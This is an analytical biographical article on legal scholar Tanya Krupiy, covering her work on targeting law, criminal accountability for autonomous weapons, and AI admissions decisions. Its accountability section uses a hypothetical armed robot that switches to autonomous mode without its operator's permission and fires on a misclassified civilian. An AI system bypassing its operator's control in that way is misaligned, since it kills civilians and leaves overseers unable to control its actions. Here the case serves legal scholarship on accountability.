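# Tetyana (Tanya) Krupiy: her career and her work on the law of war and artificial intelligence

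## Education, academic posts and the change of subject

Tetyana (Tanya) Krupiy is a legal scholar at Newcastle University in England. She writes about public international law, the law that binds states, and how it applies to new technology. In her early work, she examined what the law allows armed forces to attack and whether a weapon that picks its own targets could comply with it. Since about 2019 she has written mainly about organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) to make decisions about people, such as which applicants a university admits. She argues that these systems can deepen the disadvantage of groups that have long faced discrimination, and that legislatures should reserve some decisions for humans.

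### Education and posts

Krupiy holds a Master of Laws in public international law, with distinction, from the London School of Economics and a doctorate in law from the University of Essex, according to the University of Oxford's profile *Tanya Krupiy*, the fullest summary of her career. Her university biographies do not list a first degree, or the title, year or supervisor of her doctoral thesis.

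Krupiy's earliest dated post is a postdoctoral fellowship at McGill University in Montreal, funded by Canada's federal Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council. She held it when her book *A Toolbox for the Application of the Rules of Targeting* came out in March 2016. The 461-page book appeared after her doctorate, but the publisher's description does not identify it as her thesis. She had published two long journal articles on the law of war in 2015, *Of Souls, Spirits and Ghosts* in June and *A Case against Relying Solely on Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance Technology* in July.

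By 2019 she had moved to Tilburg University in the Netherlands. Emory University's profile *Tanya Krupiy* lists her as a legal researcher in Law, Technology, Markets and Society at Tilburg Law School, while the Oxford profile describes the post as a postdoctoral fellowship. Her starting date is not public, but Tilburg's repository marks her article *Regulating a Game Changer* (September 2018) as work from outside the university, so she probably wrote all or most of it before she arrived.

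Emory has a profile of Krupiy because she was a visiting scholar in its programme on vulnerability theory in 2019. In this legal theory, the American scholar Martha Albertson Fineman argues that all people are vulnerable and depend on institutions, so the state must answer for how institutions distribute support. Krupiy used the theory as the framework for her next major article, *A vulnerability analysis* (Krupiy, 2020). In the acknowledgments, she thanked Fineman and four others for comments on the talk from which the article grew, and the Dutch legal scholar Corien Prins for comments on a draft. The article came out in September 2020 and still carried her Tilburg address.

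She moved to Newcastle at some point in the following three years. The University of Oxford profile includes no post between Tilburg and Newcastle. The feed of Newcastle's Law and Futures Research Group named her as a member in October 2023, when she gave two conference papers within a few weeks. She spoke at Cambridge on the human oversight of AI that human rights law requires, and in Leicester on a legal test for prohibiting discrimination by AI. She was a research visitor at Oxford in Trinity (summer) Term 2024. In August 2026 Newcastle Law School's *Staff Profile* page listed her as Lecturer in Digital Law, Policy and Society, a post roughly equivalent to assistant professor in the United States.

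### From the battlefield to automated decisions

The table lists a selection of her publications. The titles for 2023 to 2025 come from Newcastle University's repository list, *Browsing publications by Dr Tanya Krupiy*.

| Year | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | *Of Souls, Spirits and Ghosts* | How the law on attacks applies to lethal autonomous robots |
| 2015 | *A Case against Relying Solely on Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance Technology* | Limits of surveillance technology for identifying targets |
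| 2016 | *A Toolbox for the Application of the Rules of Targeting* | How commanders interpret the law on attacks |
| 2018 | *Regulating a Game Changer* | Who is criminally accountable when an autonomous weapon triggers a crime |
| 2020 | *A vulnerability analysis* | AI decision-making and social justice, with university admissions as the case |
| 2023 | *Disability discrimination in the digital realm* | How the UN disability convention applies to AI decisions |
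| 2024 | *What role artificial intelligence could play* | Whether AI could help to judge the legality of military operations in Ukraine |
| 2024 | *The need to update the Equality Act 2010* | Gaps in British discrimination law |
| 2025 | *Mapping artificial intelligence and human intersections* | Harm, governance and human rights |

Everything in the table up to 2018 concerns war, but the 2020 article does not. Krupiy's blog post *Modelling the rules of targeting*, dated 17 June 2018, was still about military attacks. Footnotes in the opening pages of the 2020 article show that she consulted its web sources between February and August 2019. One was a Council of Europe declaration on algorithms, adopted on 13 February 2019, which she looked up two days later. She was therefore working on the new subject by early 2019, and the change probably took months rather than years, although it looks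 slower from the publication dates alone.

Her descriptions of her own interests changed in the same way. The author's note to the 2016 book lists her fields as the law of war, international criminal law and international human rights law, with a special interest in regulating new technologies, so her interest in technology predates the change. The Emory University profile omits the law of war and criminal law. It lists public international law, human rights law, legal theory, and science and technology studies, and describes her current project as a study of the nature of AI decision-making systems and their effects on people's lives. According to the profile, she wanted to bring in the voices of communities with a history of discrimination and disadvantage. The University of Windsor's *Bio- Tetyana (Tanya) Krupiy*, an undated note for a symposium from the same Tilburg period, repeats most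 of this and adds the aim of designing regulation so that innovation serves citizens' well-being. The Emory profile may leave out war because it was written for a programme on vulnerability, but the Windsor note, written for a different host, leaves it out too.

Krupiy later returned to the law of war. Her 2024 Oxford profile and her author page on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, both list all three fields from 2016 as her areas of expertise. In 2024, after a Russian missile attack on Kyiv and Kharkiv in January, she wrote on the blog about whether AI could help evaluate the legality of military operations, using the fighting in Ukraine as her case. In September the Law and Futures Research Group announced an article on the same question in the Spanish magazine *Tiempo de Paz*.

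The return was a small part of her output. Of the seven titles Newcastle University lists for 2024, only these two are on war. Two others use media ecology, an approach that studies technologies as environments that shape how people live. The remaining three call for changes to legislation. Two of them concern Britain's Equality Act, and Krupiy's *The need to update the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a post on a Newcastle blog, concerns the European Union's AI law. None of the four titles for 2025 concerns war. Two of those are submissions to British public inquiries, one of them to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. At Oxford in 2024 she described her current research as covering discrimination by organisations that use AI and the United Kingdom's compliance with its human rights obligations.

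The repository lists no titles from 2026. Newcastle has paused new entries, so she may have published work this year that isn't listed there.

### The law of war and human rights law

When Krupiy changed subject, she also moved from one body of law to another. International humanitarian law (IHL), the lawyers' name for the law of war, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. The same limits bind every party, regardless of who was right to go to war. Its main treaties are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their later protocols. The first protocol, from 1977, contains the most detailed rules on attacks. Some military powers, including the United States, never ratified it, though they accept that its core principles bind them as customary law.

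IHL has three rules of targeting, which govern who and what armed forces may attack and with what care. To see how they apply, suppose a commander receives a report that a warehouse at the edge of a town holds rockets.

The first rule, distinction, requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A warehouse is normally a civilian object, but it becomes a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting and regain it afterwards, so whether a person may be attacked can change from hour to hour. If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, the attacker must assume that they are. The decision to attack therefore depends largely on interpreting behaviour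 correctly. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), a campaigning report against autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch says that a soldier has to understand the intentions behind a person's behaviour to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening enemy combatant.

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the commander expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage he or she anticipates. An attack on rockets next to family homes may therefore be lawful even if it will kill civilians. No treaty specifies how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify. Because the test depends on what the commander could reasonably foresee, a strike may have been unlawful even if, by luck, it hurt nobody. It may also have been lawful if it killed a family whom no reasonable check would have revealed.

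The third rule requires precautions, which in practice start before the other two rules apply because a commander needs information to apply them. The attacker must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce the harm to civilians, and warn them of the attack if circumstances permit. If it becomes clear that the warehouse holds only grain, the attacker must call off the strike. The duty to take precautions remains even when the expected harm would not be excessive, so if the street outside is empty at night and waiting until then would not reduce the military advantage, the commander has to wait.

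Words such as "excessive" and "feasible" are imprecise. According to the publisher's summary of Krupiy's book, this is deliberate, because commanders need room to judge each situation. The imprecision also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a particular operation complied with the law.

International human rights law governs what a state owes to the people under its authority, in peacetime as well as in war. It mainly binds states, while IHL also binds armed groups that fight against a government. The two differ most over killing. Under human rights law, a police officer may use deadly force only when there is no other way to protect life. Under IHL, on the usual reading, a soldier may attack enemy combatants because of their status, even if they pose no threat at that moment.

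Human rights law also covers areas of ordinary life that the rules of targeting do not, including schooling, work and state benefits. Several of its treaties prohibit discrimination, including two on particular groups, the UN conventions on discrimination against women (CEDAW, 1979) and on the rights of persons with disabilities (CRPD, 2006). The general treaties list protected characteristics, such as race, sex, religion and birth. Krupiy points out that these lists are not exhaustive, so a person can claim protection on an unlisted ground. This matters because AI can sort people by characteristics that no legislator thought of.

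Human rights law still applies in wartime. In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, held that the right not to be arbitrarily deprived of life continues in war, but that the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law (IHL), determines what counts as arbitrary. International criminal law also applies, making individuals answerable for war crimes. Grzebyk (2022), in *Sources, Scope, and Application of the Law on Legitimate Targets*, describes the law on targeting as spread across all three branches, with IHL the most directly relevant. Krupiy's two 2015 articles and her book belong mainly to IHL, while her 2018 article, on who should answer for a crime triggered by an autonomous weapon, belongs to criminal law.

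## Targeting law and autonomous weapons

### How much risk attackers must accept

Krupiy's 2016 book, *A Toolbox for the Application of the Rules of Targeting*, discusses the difficulty that such imprecise rules create for outsiders. Armed forces publish little about how commanders interpret the rules, so outsiders cannot see the reasoning that led from the rule to the damage. Krupiy gives the 2011 bombing of Libya as an example. The coalition had a mandate to protect civilians, but commentators still questioned whether its commanders had followed the law.

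To reconstruct how commanders reason, Krupiy studied military operations from Desert Storm, the American-led campaign that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, to Protective Edge, Israel's 2014 operation in Gaza. From these cases she derived principles that describe how commanders work out what the rules require of them. She also used psychology to explain how they conclude that circumstances do not permit a warning before an attack. Because these principles are descriptive, they cannot show that the commanders reasoned lawfully. Krupiy does make one firm claim about the law itself, contending that attackers have a duty to accept some risk to themselves to reduce the danger to civilians.

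Precautions can endanger the attacker's own troops. A pilot who flies lower to see the target better is easier to shoot down, and a patrol sent to inspect a building may be ambushed. Many states read the duty to take "feasible" precautions as a duty to do whatever is practicable in the circumstances, taking military considerations into account. A commander can then argue that the safety of his troops is one of those considerations. Krupiy's reading limits this argument but doesn't specify how much risk the troops must accept.

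In *A Case against Relying Solely on Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance Technology*, Krupiy argues that for some targets surveillance technology alone is not enough, even though a drone can inspect a target without endangering anyone. States had come to rely on such technology both to find potential targets and to confirm them at the moment of attack. In her view, it affects which intelligence attackers decide to gather and how they verify a target, and it often leaves out the context they need to interpret what they see. Attackers who observe the target directly understand more of what is happening on the ground.

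She objects to relying on drone technology alone, and only for certain types of target. A column of tanks is recognizable from any height, but armed men at a roadside may be fighters or the guards at a wedding, and a camera may not show which. Somebody has to go close enough to look, and according to the book, attackers must accept that kind of risk.

### Turning distinction into a number

Her other 2015 article, *Of Souls, Spirits and Ghosts*, concerns weapons that operate without a human observer, which she then called lethal autonomous robots and later lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Because the rules of targeting are written for human decision-makers, Krupiy begins with the qualities a robot would need to approximate human decision-making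 and apply those rules in battle.

She then turns to the degree of certainty that distinction requires. A learning machine needs this certainty expressed as a number, which soldiers are not asked to give. *Unravelling Power Dynamics in Organizations* (2017), an article on criminal accountability, describes how such a machine compares the probabilities of two hypotheses, for instance that a building is a civilian object and that it is a military objective. Somebody has to decide how probable the military hypothesis must be before the machine may fire. In the 2015 article, Krupiy analyses state practice, meaning how states behave and what they accept, and proposes a way to translate the required certainty into a number. She also identifies the reliability rate that the robots would have to meet.

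Other writers have since discussed this conversion of legal judgements into quantities. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, a paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, treats it as a general effect of using AI in targeting. Distinction is probably easier to quantify than proportionality, which would require a common measure for civilian lives and military advantage.

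A machine's reliability differs from the certainty that a given target is a combatant. Suppose a robot correctly classifies 95 per cent of the combatants and 95 per cent of the civilians it encounters. In a town with 100 combatants and 900 civilians, it marks 95 combatants and 45 civilians as targets, so almost a third of its targets are civilians. At a front line with 900 combatants and 100 civilians, it marks 855 combatants and 5 civilians, so fewer than one in a hundred of its targets are civilians. If the law required 90 per cent certainty about each target, the robot would meet that standard at the front line but not in the town.

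A reliability rate for the machine alone therefore isn't enough to determine whether using it is lawful. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, Wood makes a related point. He argues that critics call autonomous weapons too unreliable to use because they assess only the machine and leave out the humans involved. His objection is to critics in general. It would count against Krupiy if she meant a single rate to hold on every battlefield, but much less if she meant a rate that varied with the place and the people there.

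Krupiy applied the rules to three kinds of robot, those that run on a fixed algorithm, those that learn from battlefield experience, and those that emulate a human brain. In her 2017 article, she distinguishes the first two by their predictability. A weapon that follows preset rules, such as a landmine, behaves predictably. A learning robot can cope with changing surroundings and incomplete information, but its makers can't foresee everything it will do. It may use a neural network, which adjusts the strength of its internal connections as it encounters new cases, or a genetic algorithm, which rearranges its own program by trial and error until it finds an adequate solution. These changes accumulate, and an operator can learn about them only by watching how the robot performs.

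Emulating a brain would matter because, in Krupiy's view, existing robots do not understand social values and cannot reflect on why a choice is desirable, so they cannot make assessments that depend on context. She cites her 2015 article for this claim. She allows that the case for comparing robots to humans would be stronger if researchers built machines that understood human emotions.

Krupiy gives the example of a soldier who is on the way to reinforce a unit and finds a child in a well, whose rescue would take ten minutes. The soldier weighs the child's life against the comrades who may die because of the delay and the chance of still winning the battle. In her example, a robot would not detect the dilemma. The example proves less than it seems to, because Krupiy concedes that people attempt such rescues without any legal duty, and a robot that went past the well would break no rule of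 targeting. Her point about orders is stronger, because customary law requires soldiers to disobey manifestly unlawful orders, which they can do only if they recognise them.

Some of her technical evidence is out of date. She cites a 2012 article for the claim that robots cannot see well enough to distinguish combatants from civilians, and the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to praise Hitler from internet users in 2016. Current systems recognise objects and follow context far better. Her argument about understanding does not depend on the quality of machine vision, but it is now harder to support with examples of machines missing the obvious.

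Heller (2023) favours the use of autonomous weapons and stresses the cognitive biases and negative emotions that affect human targeting. He argues against critics who appeal to human judgement, and Krupiy is plainly one of them. The soldier at the well in her example is calm, well informed and kind. Yet she also quotes an Israeli paratrooper who recalled that in combat he did not deliberate and worked "like a machine, like a robot". She replies that armies also value initiative, and that Israeli commanders speak with contempt of soldiers who merely execute tasks.

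Bo's *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) responds to Heller rather than Krupiy. Bo considers the comparison between humans and autonomous weapons flawed and rejects the prediction that the weapons will reach unprecedented accuracy. The comparison is questionable because engineers choose the training data and commanders choose the battlefield, so human error already affects the weapons' results. Bo also disputes that mistakes in war, whether or not AI causes them, must always leave gaps in accountability.

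### Who answers for an unlawful strike

Krupiy also thinks the law can close the gap, but not with existing doctrine. The 2017 article opens with an example in which an operator remotely controls an armed robot. The programmer designed the robot to enter autonomous mode only with the operator's permission, but the software is so complex that the robot switches without that permission. It then misclassifies a civilian as hostile and fires.

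Krupiy argues that the robot itself cannot be held responsible. She adopts an account of moral agency in which an agent must be able to intend an action, choose it autonomously and perform it. A robot can perform an action, but it cannot form intent because it cannot reflect on its beliefs and decide whether to hold them. International crimes require a culpable state of mind. In *Regulating a Game Changer* (2018), Krupiy adds that redefining moral agency to include these weapons would not serve the goals of international criminal law, including deterrence, since a prison sentence does not deter software.

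Several scholars had proposed command responsibility as the solution. Under this doctrine, a superior is criminally liable for subordinates' crimes if he or she knew or had reason to know of them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The superior must have "effective control" over the subordinates, which international courts define as the material ability to prevent and punish their crimes. Krupiy examines the people involved with the robot and finds that hardly any of them have such control.

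The operator has effective control as long as the software carries out instructions correctly, so an operator who orders the robot to shoot a civilian is liable. In the example, the robot has bypassed the operator. The operator cannot discipline it as a commander disciplines a disobedient soldier, and may not know anything is wrong unless the system displays a warning. The commander supervises the operator and must prevent misuse or tampering, but has no authority over the software's design. An ordinary programmer has written one part of a program that may have millions of lines.

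Krupiy discusses the head programmer at greatest length, weighing arguments for and against liability. The head programmer approved the code and could have removed unsuitable components. In *Orić*, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a superior's means of preventing crimes mattered more than knowing who the perpetrators were. Both points favour liability. She decides against it because the software keeps changing after delivery, one person cannot monitor every robot the company has sold, and a superior must have control at the time of the crime. If the head programmer lacks control, so do the managers above. Procurement officials, who choose which weapons to buy, rarely command anyone in the field.

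Krupiy calls the result paradoxical because the doctrine of command responsibility exists to make armed forces obey the law, yet it does not cover the people best placed to make the robot obey it. She could have reached the same conclusion more directly. As she notes in passing, command responsibility applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime with the required mental element, and on her account a robot has no mental element. Her longer argument makes the conclusion depend partly on technology. She says a head programmer's position would meet more of the criteria for effective control if tools allowed that person to track the software's internal workings.

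In *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) start from a similar premise to Krupiy's but reach the opposite conclusion. They accept that systems which learn from experience produce unpredictable outcomes and make meaningful human control harder, but after analysing AI systems used in Gaza, they still recommend applying command responsibility to AI target selection. Their disagreement with Krupiy may be smaller than it looks, because they are considering different situations. When software proposes a target and people approve and carry out the strike, a commander has human subordinates to supervise, whereas in Krupiy's example the robot attacks without anyone else involved.

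Her 2017 replacement for effective control draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault's view that people exercise power by narrowing the actions open to others. Executives narrow the choices of programmers, and programmers narrow what the robot can do. If applied strictly, the theory would blame the maker of a robot without defects, along with the operator, for a murder the operator deliberately ordered. Krupiy rejects that outcome because it violates personal culpability, the principle that people answer only for crimes in which they took part.

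Her proposed test covers people with a substantial role in deciding to build the weapon and in organising the body that built it, and people with substantial input into its design. It also covers anyone able to notice that a crime is about to happen and end the mission. It does not cover ordinary programmers. She wanted a test that would fit terrorist cells as well as corporations, so she compared how companies, armies and rebel groups exercise power over their members. Some of the evidence is remote from weapons development, such as the study of insurance companies on which she bases her Nigerian example.

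The 2018 article replaces power with authority. Krupiy names six roles that should share accountability: a senior political leader, the senior defence official who makes policy on these weapons, the manufacturer, the designer, the military commander and the operator. Her reason is that the weapon and these people form a "matrix of relations", in which each depends on the others. She sets two criteria. One is whether the person exercised authority over the weapon, directly or through someone else. The other is whether the person exercised authority over how the weapon was integrated with its operator. Applied to the robot that switched modes, they might come out like this:

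| Role | Authority over the weapon | Authority over its integration with the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Political leader | Through the defence ministry | Doubtful |
| Defence official | Through policy on its use | Yes, if the policy sets out how operators supervise it |
| Manufacturer | Through its designers | Through its designers |
| Designer | Direct, through the software | Yes: the permission requirement is part of the design |
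| Commander | Through the operator | Partly, through training and orders |
| Operator | Direct, until the robot switched modes | Probably none |

The journal's abstract joins the criteria with "and", whereas the abstract in Tilburg University's repository joins them with "or". "Or" better fits Krupiy's list of people who should be held accountable, because it allows the criteria to cover all six, while "and" would exclude the operator and perhaps the political leader.

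A prosecutor would still have to prove that a person who met the test had a culpable state of mind. In 2017 Krupiy thought it uncontroversial to prosecute people who met her test and acted with intent or recklessness. For organisational leaders, head programmers and procurement officials, she suggested applying the lower standard used for command responsibility. A head programmer would be accountable if he or she knew, or had reason to know, of a real risk that the design might trigger a war crime.

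Critics of individual liability worry about punishing people who meant no harm. Two of them, Rebecca Crootof and Daniel Hammond, wrote before Krupiy's article. Crootof considers it unjust to punish operators who may be unable to prevent the crime, and prefers to hold the state responsible. Hammond would have the state compensate victims, because when nobody acted intentionally or negligently, the state that chose to acquire the weapon is the most blameworthy party. Krupiy replies that courts should pursue both individuals and states, because prosecutions would deter armed groups from building unreliable weapons and officials from buying them, while proceedings against the state would compensate victims' families.

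Krupiy's own premises strengthen this worry. She writes that weapons running on AI carry an "inherent" risk, and that procurement officials know how little programmers can foresee. Anyone who approves a learning weapon would then have reason to know of a real risk. On that reading, the standard comes close to a ban on such weapons, which criminal courts would enforce. She could avoid this result if "real risk" meant something more than the risk every learning weapon carries, but the 2017 article does not make that distinction.

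### AI as an aid to investigators, and the state of the law

In 2024 Krupiy turned from the use of AI in attacks to its use in judging them. Her post on EJIL: Talk! begins with that January's strike on Kyiv and Kharkiv, in which Russia fired 41 missiles and air defences shot down 21. International humanitarian law prohibits attacks whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians, but that purpose is difficult to prove. In *What role artificial intelligence could play*, Krupiy (2024) suggests that lawyers and civil society groups use AI to estimate how far an operation departed from what a "reasonable" commander would have planned and carried out. They could then use the findings to press states to comply with the law.

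Krupiy says AI may supplement the traditional evaluation but must not replace it. This fits her earlier doubts about machine judgement, because the software would measure a deviation and people would decide what it meant. The proposal is appealing because investigators have so many cases. In the longer Spanish version, *Puede la tecnología de la inteligencia artificial ayudar a las organizaciones* (2024), she reports that Ukrainian authorities were investigating more than 122,000 suspected war crimes. But the proposal runs into the problem with which her book began. A model of the reasonable commander needs examples of how reasonable commanders decide, and armed forces publish few of them. Investigators also seldom know what the attacker knew at the time, which is what the legal test depends on.

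The law on autonomous weapons remains unsettled. In 2017 Krupiy called for a new legal category for weapons with AI capabilities and a new treaty to govern them. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has urged states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects are not sufficiently predictable. Accountability is also unsettled. *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons*, a March 2026 post from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, opened a series on the subject and pointed to heavy Chinese and Russian investment in the technology.

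Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. A formal group of governmental experts first met in 2017. States have long disagreed about whether any new rules should be legally binding.

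## AI decision-making as an institution

When Krupiy wrote about weapons, she traced a robot's actions back to the people who commissioned and designed it. She takes a similar approach to software that decides university admissions in *A vulnerability analysis*, published in *Computer Law & Security Review* in 2020. She argues that such software, together with the choices people make in building it, works as a social institution. It can do harm even when it applies the same rule to everyone. She would reserve for humans the decisions that depend on judging a person's capabilities.

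### Why she calls it a process

Krupiy describes AI decision-making as a "process" rather than using the more usual word, "system". "System" draws attention to the machine and its components and leaves out the choices people made before the machine existed. "Process" includes those choices. It also makes comparison with human admissions easier, since those too begin when somebody decides what kind of student the university wants.

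In her account, the process starts when computer scientists frame a problem by choosing what the software will predict. A university may want "good students", but the developers need something measurable, such as examination marks. They then convert records into a format the software can use and label them. The software builds a model from these records by finding correlations, without interpreting them. Krupiy's example is that ice cream consumption and shark attacks rise together because both are more common in warm weather.

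The model then sorts people into groups. In unsupervised learning, the software finds the groups itself from shared characteristics. In supervised learning, the developers set a criterion and the software sorts people by how likely they are to meet it. Either way, it predicts a new applicant's performance from the results of people it treats as similar. Finally, a decision rule turns the prediction into an offer or a rejection. The rule may select the applicants with the highest scores, or it may give up some accuracy for fairness.

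This process can represent qualities such as creativity or teamwork only through numbers, which may measure them poorly. Krupiy cites research at Yale in which scores on the Graduate Record Examination, a test for applicants to graduate programmes, did not accurately predict how lecturers rated psychology students' analytical, creative and practical skills. The model also groups people with low past marks together regardless of the cause, so it may predict poor results for a student who was ill in an examination year and has since recovered.

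Her definition covers only full automation. She says in the conclusion that if a human decides with the help of the software's analysis, the same concerns apply to an extent that depends on the software's purpose. She was less cautious in *Social injustices in the era of the fourth industrial revolution*, a symposium abstract on the same theme, where she extended her claims about the harms of prediction to cases where the software only assists.

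### What vulnerability theory adds

Krupiy takes her standard of justice from Fineman's vulnerability theory. On this theory, institutions give people resilience, the ability to recover from setbacks and take advantage of opportunities, through five kinds of resource: material goods, social networks, "human assets" such as education and employment, sources of meaning such as religion and art, and the natural environment. Equality law usually concerns the moment when somebody treats one person worse than another, but Fineman also asks how institutions had positioned the two people beforehand.

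Krupiy illustrates the difference with a thirteen-year-old in New York, whom she calls Jimmy. Five of his top-choice high schools rejected him because his grade was 85 and their cut-off was 90. This is fair if people deserve what their performance earns. Krupiy asks whether the children who got in had attended better-funded schools or had private tutors. In the United States, she reports, a school may receive a third of the funding of one in a richer district of the same city. Selection by grade also separates high and low scorers into different schools, so the low scorers miss out on contacts as well as places.

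Jimmy's case is weak evidence about AI, however, because New York's algorithm matches children to schools by fixed rules and does not learn from data. A clerk applying a cut-off of 90 would also have turned him away. Krupiy's argument against AI in particular has to rest on how a learning model represents people.

### One applicant, judged by software

Krupiy considers the AI process an institution because it governs how people deal with a university and with each other. It determines which combinations of characteristics lead to admission and how applicants can present themselves. It also creates a relationship between applicants who never meet. The model represents each applicant as a point in a geometric space, with one dimension for each recorded characteristic, and treats those whose points are close together as alike.

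Several of Krupiy's examples can be combined in one hypothetical applicant. Suppose a young mother with little support applies to a university with fully automated admissions. She has 80 per cent in mathematics and 50 per cent in English, and her school is short of English teachers. If the developers record only grades, her position is (80, 50), the same as that of a privately tutored applicant with those marks. Past students with similar marks did poorly, so the model predicts a weak result for her. It does the same for many other young mothers, whose marks are low for similar reasons. The system admits the applicants with the highest predictions, so she gets no place. Without a degree she has fewer job opportunities, which makes her existing disadvantage harder to escape.

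The developers could also record school funding and caring responsibilities. Krupiy argues that the more weight they give to socioeconomic status, the more the process expresses solidarity between applicants and the less it treats them as isolated competitors. This is true only if the decision rule counts hardship in the applicant's favour. A model that predicts examination marks may associate hardship with lower marks and so rank the young mother lower than before. The extra data would then increase segregation, which supports Krupiy's close attention to how developers frame the problem.

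Krupiy doubts that even well-meant weights would work. She relies on intersectionality, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's idea that forms of disadvantage compound one another rather than simply add up. She compares a boy of colour who has a chronic illness with a white girl who is bullied for being bisexual and cares for a relative. Nobody can say precisely which of them faces the higher barriers, so in Krupiy's view any numerical weights will misrepresent both. But an admissions officer with one place left has to make the same comparison. The officer can do it without writing down a number, which leaves more room for the details of each life but makes the judgement harder to check.

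The young mother's essay might explain all this. To show why software would miss the explanation, Krupiy uses Queen's song "I Want to Break Free". She reads it as Freddie Mercury's account of starting a homosexual relationship despite society's disapproval, and says that software which compares words by their distance in space lacks the context and empathy to see this. But Queen's bassist, John Deacon, wrote the song, so it is doubtful that the lyrics record Mercury's experience, and the example suggests that a human reader with context and empathy can also misread a text.

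Krupiy also expects people to adapt to the process. Applicants will write whatever scores well, and parents may steer their children towards friends whose habits fit the profile of a successful candidate. Software that only one institution uses could therefore change who mixes with whom outside that institution.

### Ableism and the comparison with eugenics

Krupiy uses the disability scholar Fiona Kumari Campbell's definition of ableism as a network of beliefs and practices that produces the notion of a perfect human body. She argues that software which searches for the characteristics of top performers creates such an ideal and marks other people as falling short of it.

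The ideal is partly a product of the economy. Examinations and intelligence tests reward skills that schools teach and employers pay for. Krupiy argues that people whom psychologists would now diagnose with an intellectual disability could participate fully in a farming society that puts little value on literacy. Farmers who work out how to keep a crop alive in bad conditions are using intelligence that no examination measures. Software that predicts grades therefore measures how well someone fits a social convention, and it applies that convention to the next round of admissions.

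Her comparison with eugenics is more contentious. Eugenicists measured physical and mental attributes, looked for correlations, and used the results to argue that some groups were superior and that poverty was hereditary. Krupiy sees "a degree of similarity" in models that associate groups with particular characteristics and rank them by predicted performance. She accepts that data scientists do not aim to privilege one group over another. Admissions officers also rank people, using grades, but in her view they do not claim to report on the relative capability of groups.

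Admissions models resemble eugenics in their method, but they involve no claim about heredity, which was central to eugenics. Krupiy also predicts that the models will stigmatise groups. That would require the public to learn what the models contain, yet she complains elsewhere that citizens cannot see or understand how they work. Her point about ableism is easier to defend, because repeated rejections are enough to shut people out even if the public knows nothing about the models.

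### The human alternative

Krupiy opens the article with the example of a former evaluator at Brown University who had twelve minutes to read each applicant's test scores, transcript, personal statement and several further essays. She acknowledges that a reader in such a hurry may be arbitrary or biased, and may miss an applicant's abilities or the barriers that held the applicant back. But she argues that universities can take measures against bias, and that a person who reads the file can notice an unfair pattern and report it.

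This compares the software of 2020 with the best human reading. A law requiring a human decision does little for the young mother if the person deciding still has only twelve minutes to read her application. Universities would also have to pay for more readers or consider fewer applications. Krupiy doubts that human oversight of the software is a practical compromise, because the software is redundant once somebody has read an application carefully.

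She also reports a pilot by Britain's Universities and Colleges Admissions Service. According to the service, an algorithm selected the same pool of applicants as admissions officers did. If human readers detect qualities that software erases, the two pools should have differed. Perhaps the officers relied mainly on grades and made little use of the essays, or perhaps the algorithm used information that people had already assessed. Outsiders cannot tell because the service did not reveal the design. An identical pool would also contain whatever biases the officers had. A trial cannot show how applicants would behave once they knew that software was judging them. The pilot still poses a problem for Krupiy's argument, because it suggests that human admissions in practice may not have been the holistic assessment she wants to preserve.

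### What depended on the technology of 2020

Krupiy's claim about essays is the most dated. Krupiy cites research on word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed position in a geometric space based on the words that usually appear near it. Current language models also turn text into positions in a space, but a word's position changes with the surrounding passage. These models can explain the history of "I Want to Break Free" and why many gay listeners adopted it. Software can therefore represent text geometrically and still use context, so Krupiy's advice to avoid automation wherever a decision involves "representing individuals in geometric space" is too broad.

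Krupiy writes that delegating decisions to AI will raise fewer concerns as AI comes closer to human decision-making. She adds that even if machines acquired empathy and abstract thought, society would still have to ask whether it wants "synthetic persons" to displace living decision-makers.

Better software does not affect her other premises in the same way. Someone still has to define a good applicant, grades still reflect unequal schooling, and applicants still adapt to whatever the process rewards. Her concern about politics could also apply to a model that reads essays perfectly, because people who cannot see the choices inside the software may blame themselves for a rejection and then not press the government to fix the schools.

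### Would fairer software be enough?

Many computer scientists would answer Krupiy by building fairness into the software. She discusses AI Fairness 360, IBM's free set of tools for measuring and reducing bias in models, and describes it as a way to give extra points to members of groups that have experienced discrimination. A few points might be enough to get the young mother a place.

Krupiy objects that awarding points for protected characteristics keeps the categories by which society has ranked people. She draws on queer legal theory, whose proponents reject categories of sexual orientation in order to end subordination. She also cites the legal scholar Sandra Wachter's observation that people may have reasons not to disclose a protected characteristic, in which case they would not get the points. Above all, Krupiy thinks such measures distract from the causes of inequality, which the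 state should address by reforming institutions.

These are good reasons to think technical measures are insufficient, but such measures could still help an applicant who needs a place this year and cannot wait for school reform. Krupiy's solidarity-based design would also have to record who is disadvantaged, so it would face the same problems of classification and disclosure.

Teo (2025), in *Artificial intelligence, human vulnerability and multi-level resilience*, finds a different gap. The law usually protects people whose vulnerabilities can be identified in advance, but AI can create new ones that nobody foresaw. Teo builds on Fineman's vulnerability theory but argues that it has to expand to cover what she calls "algorithmic vulnerability". She looks for resilience in individuals, in the design of technology, and in regulation and wider society.

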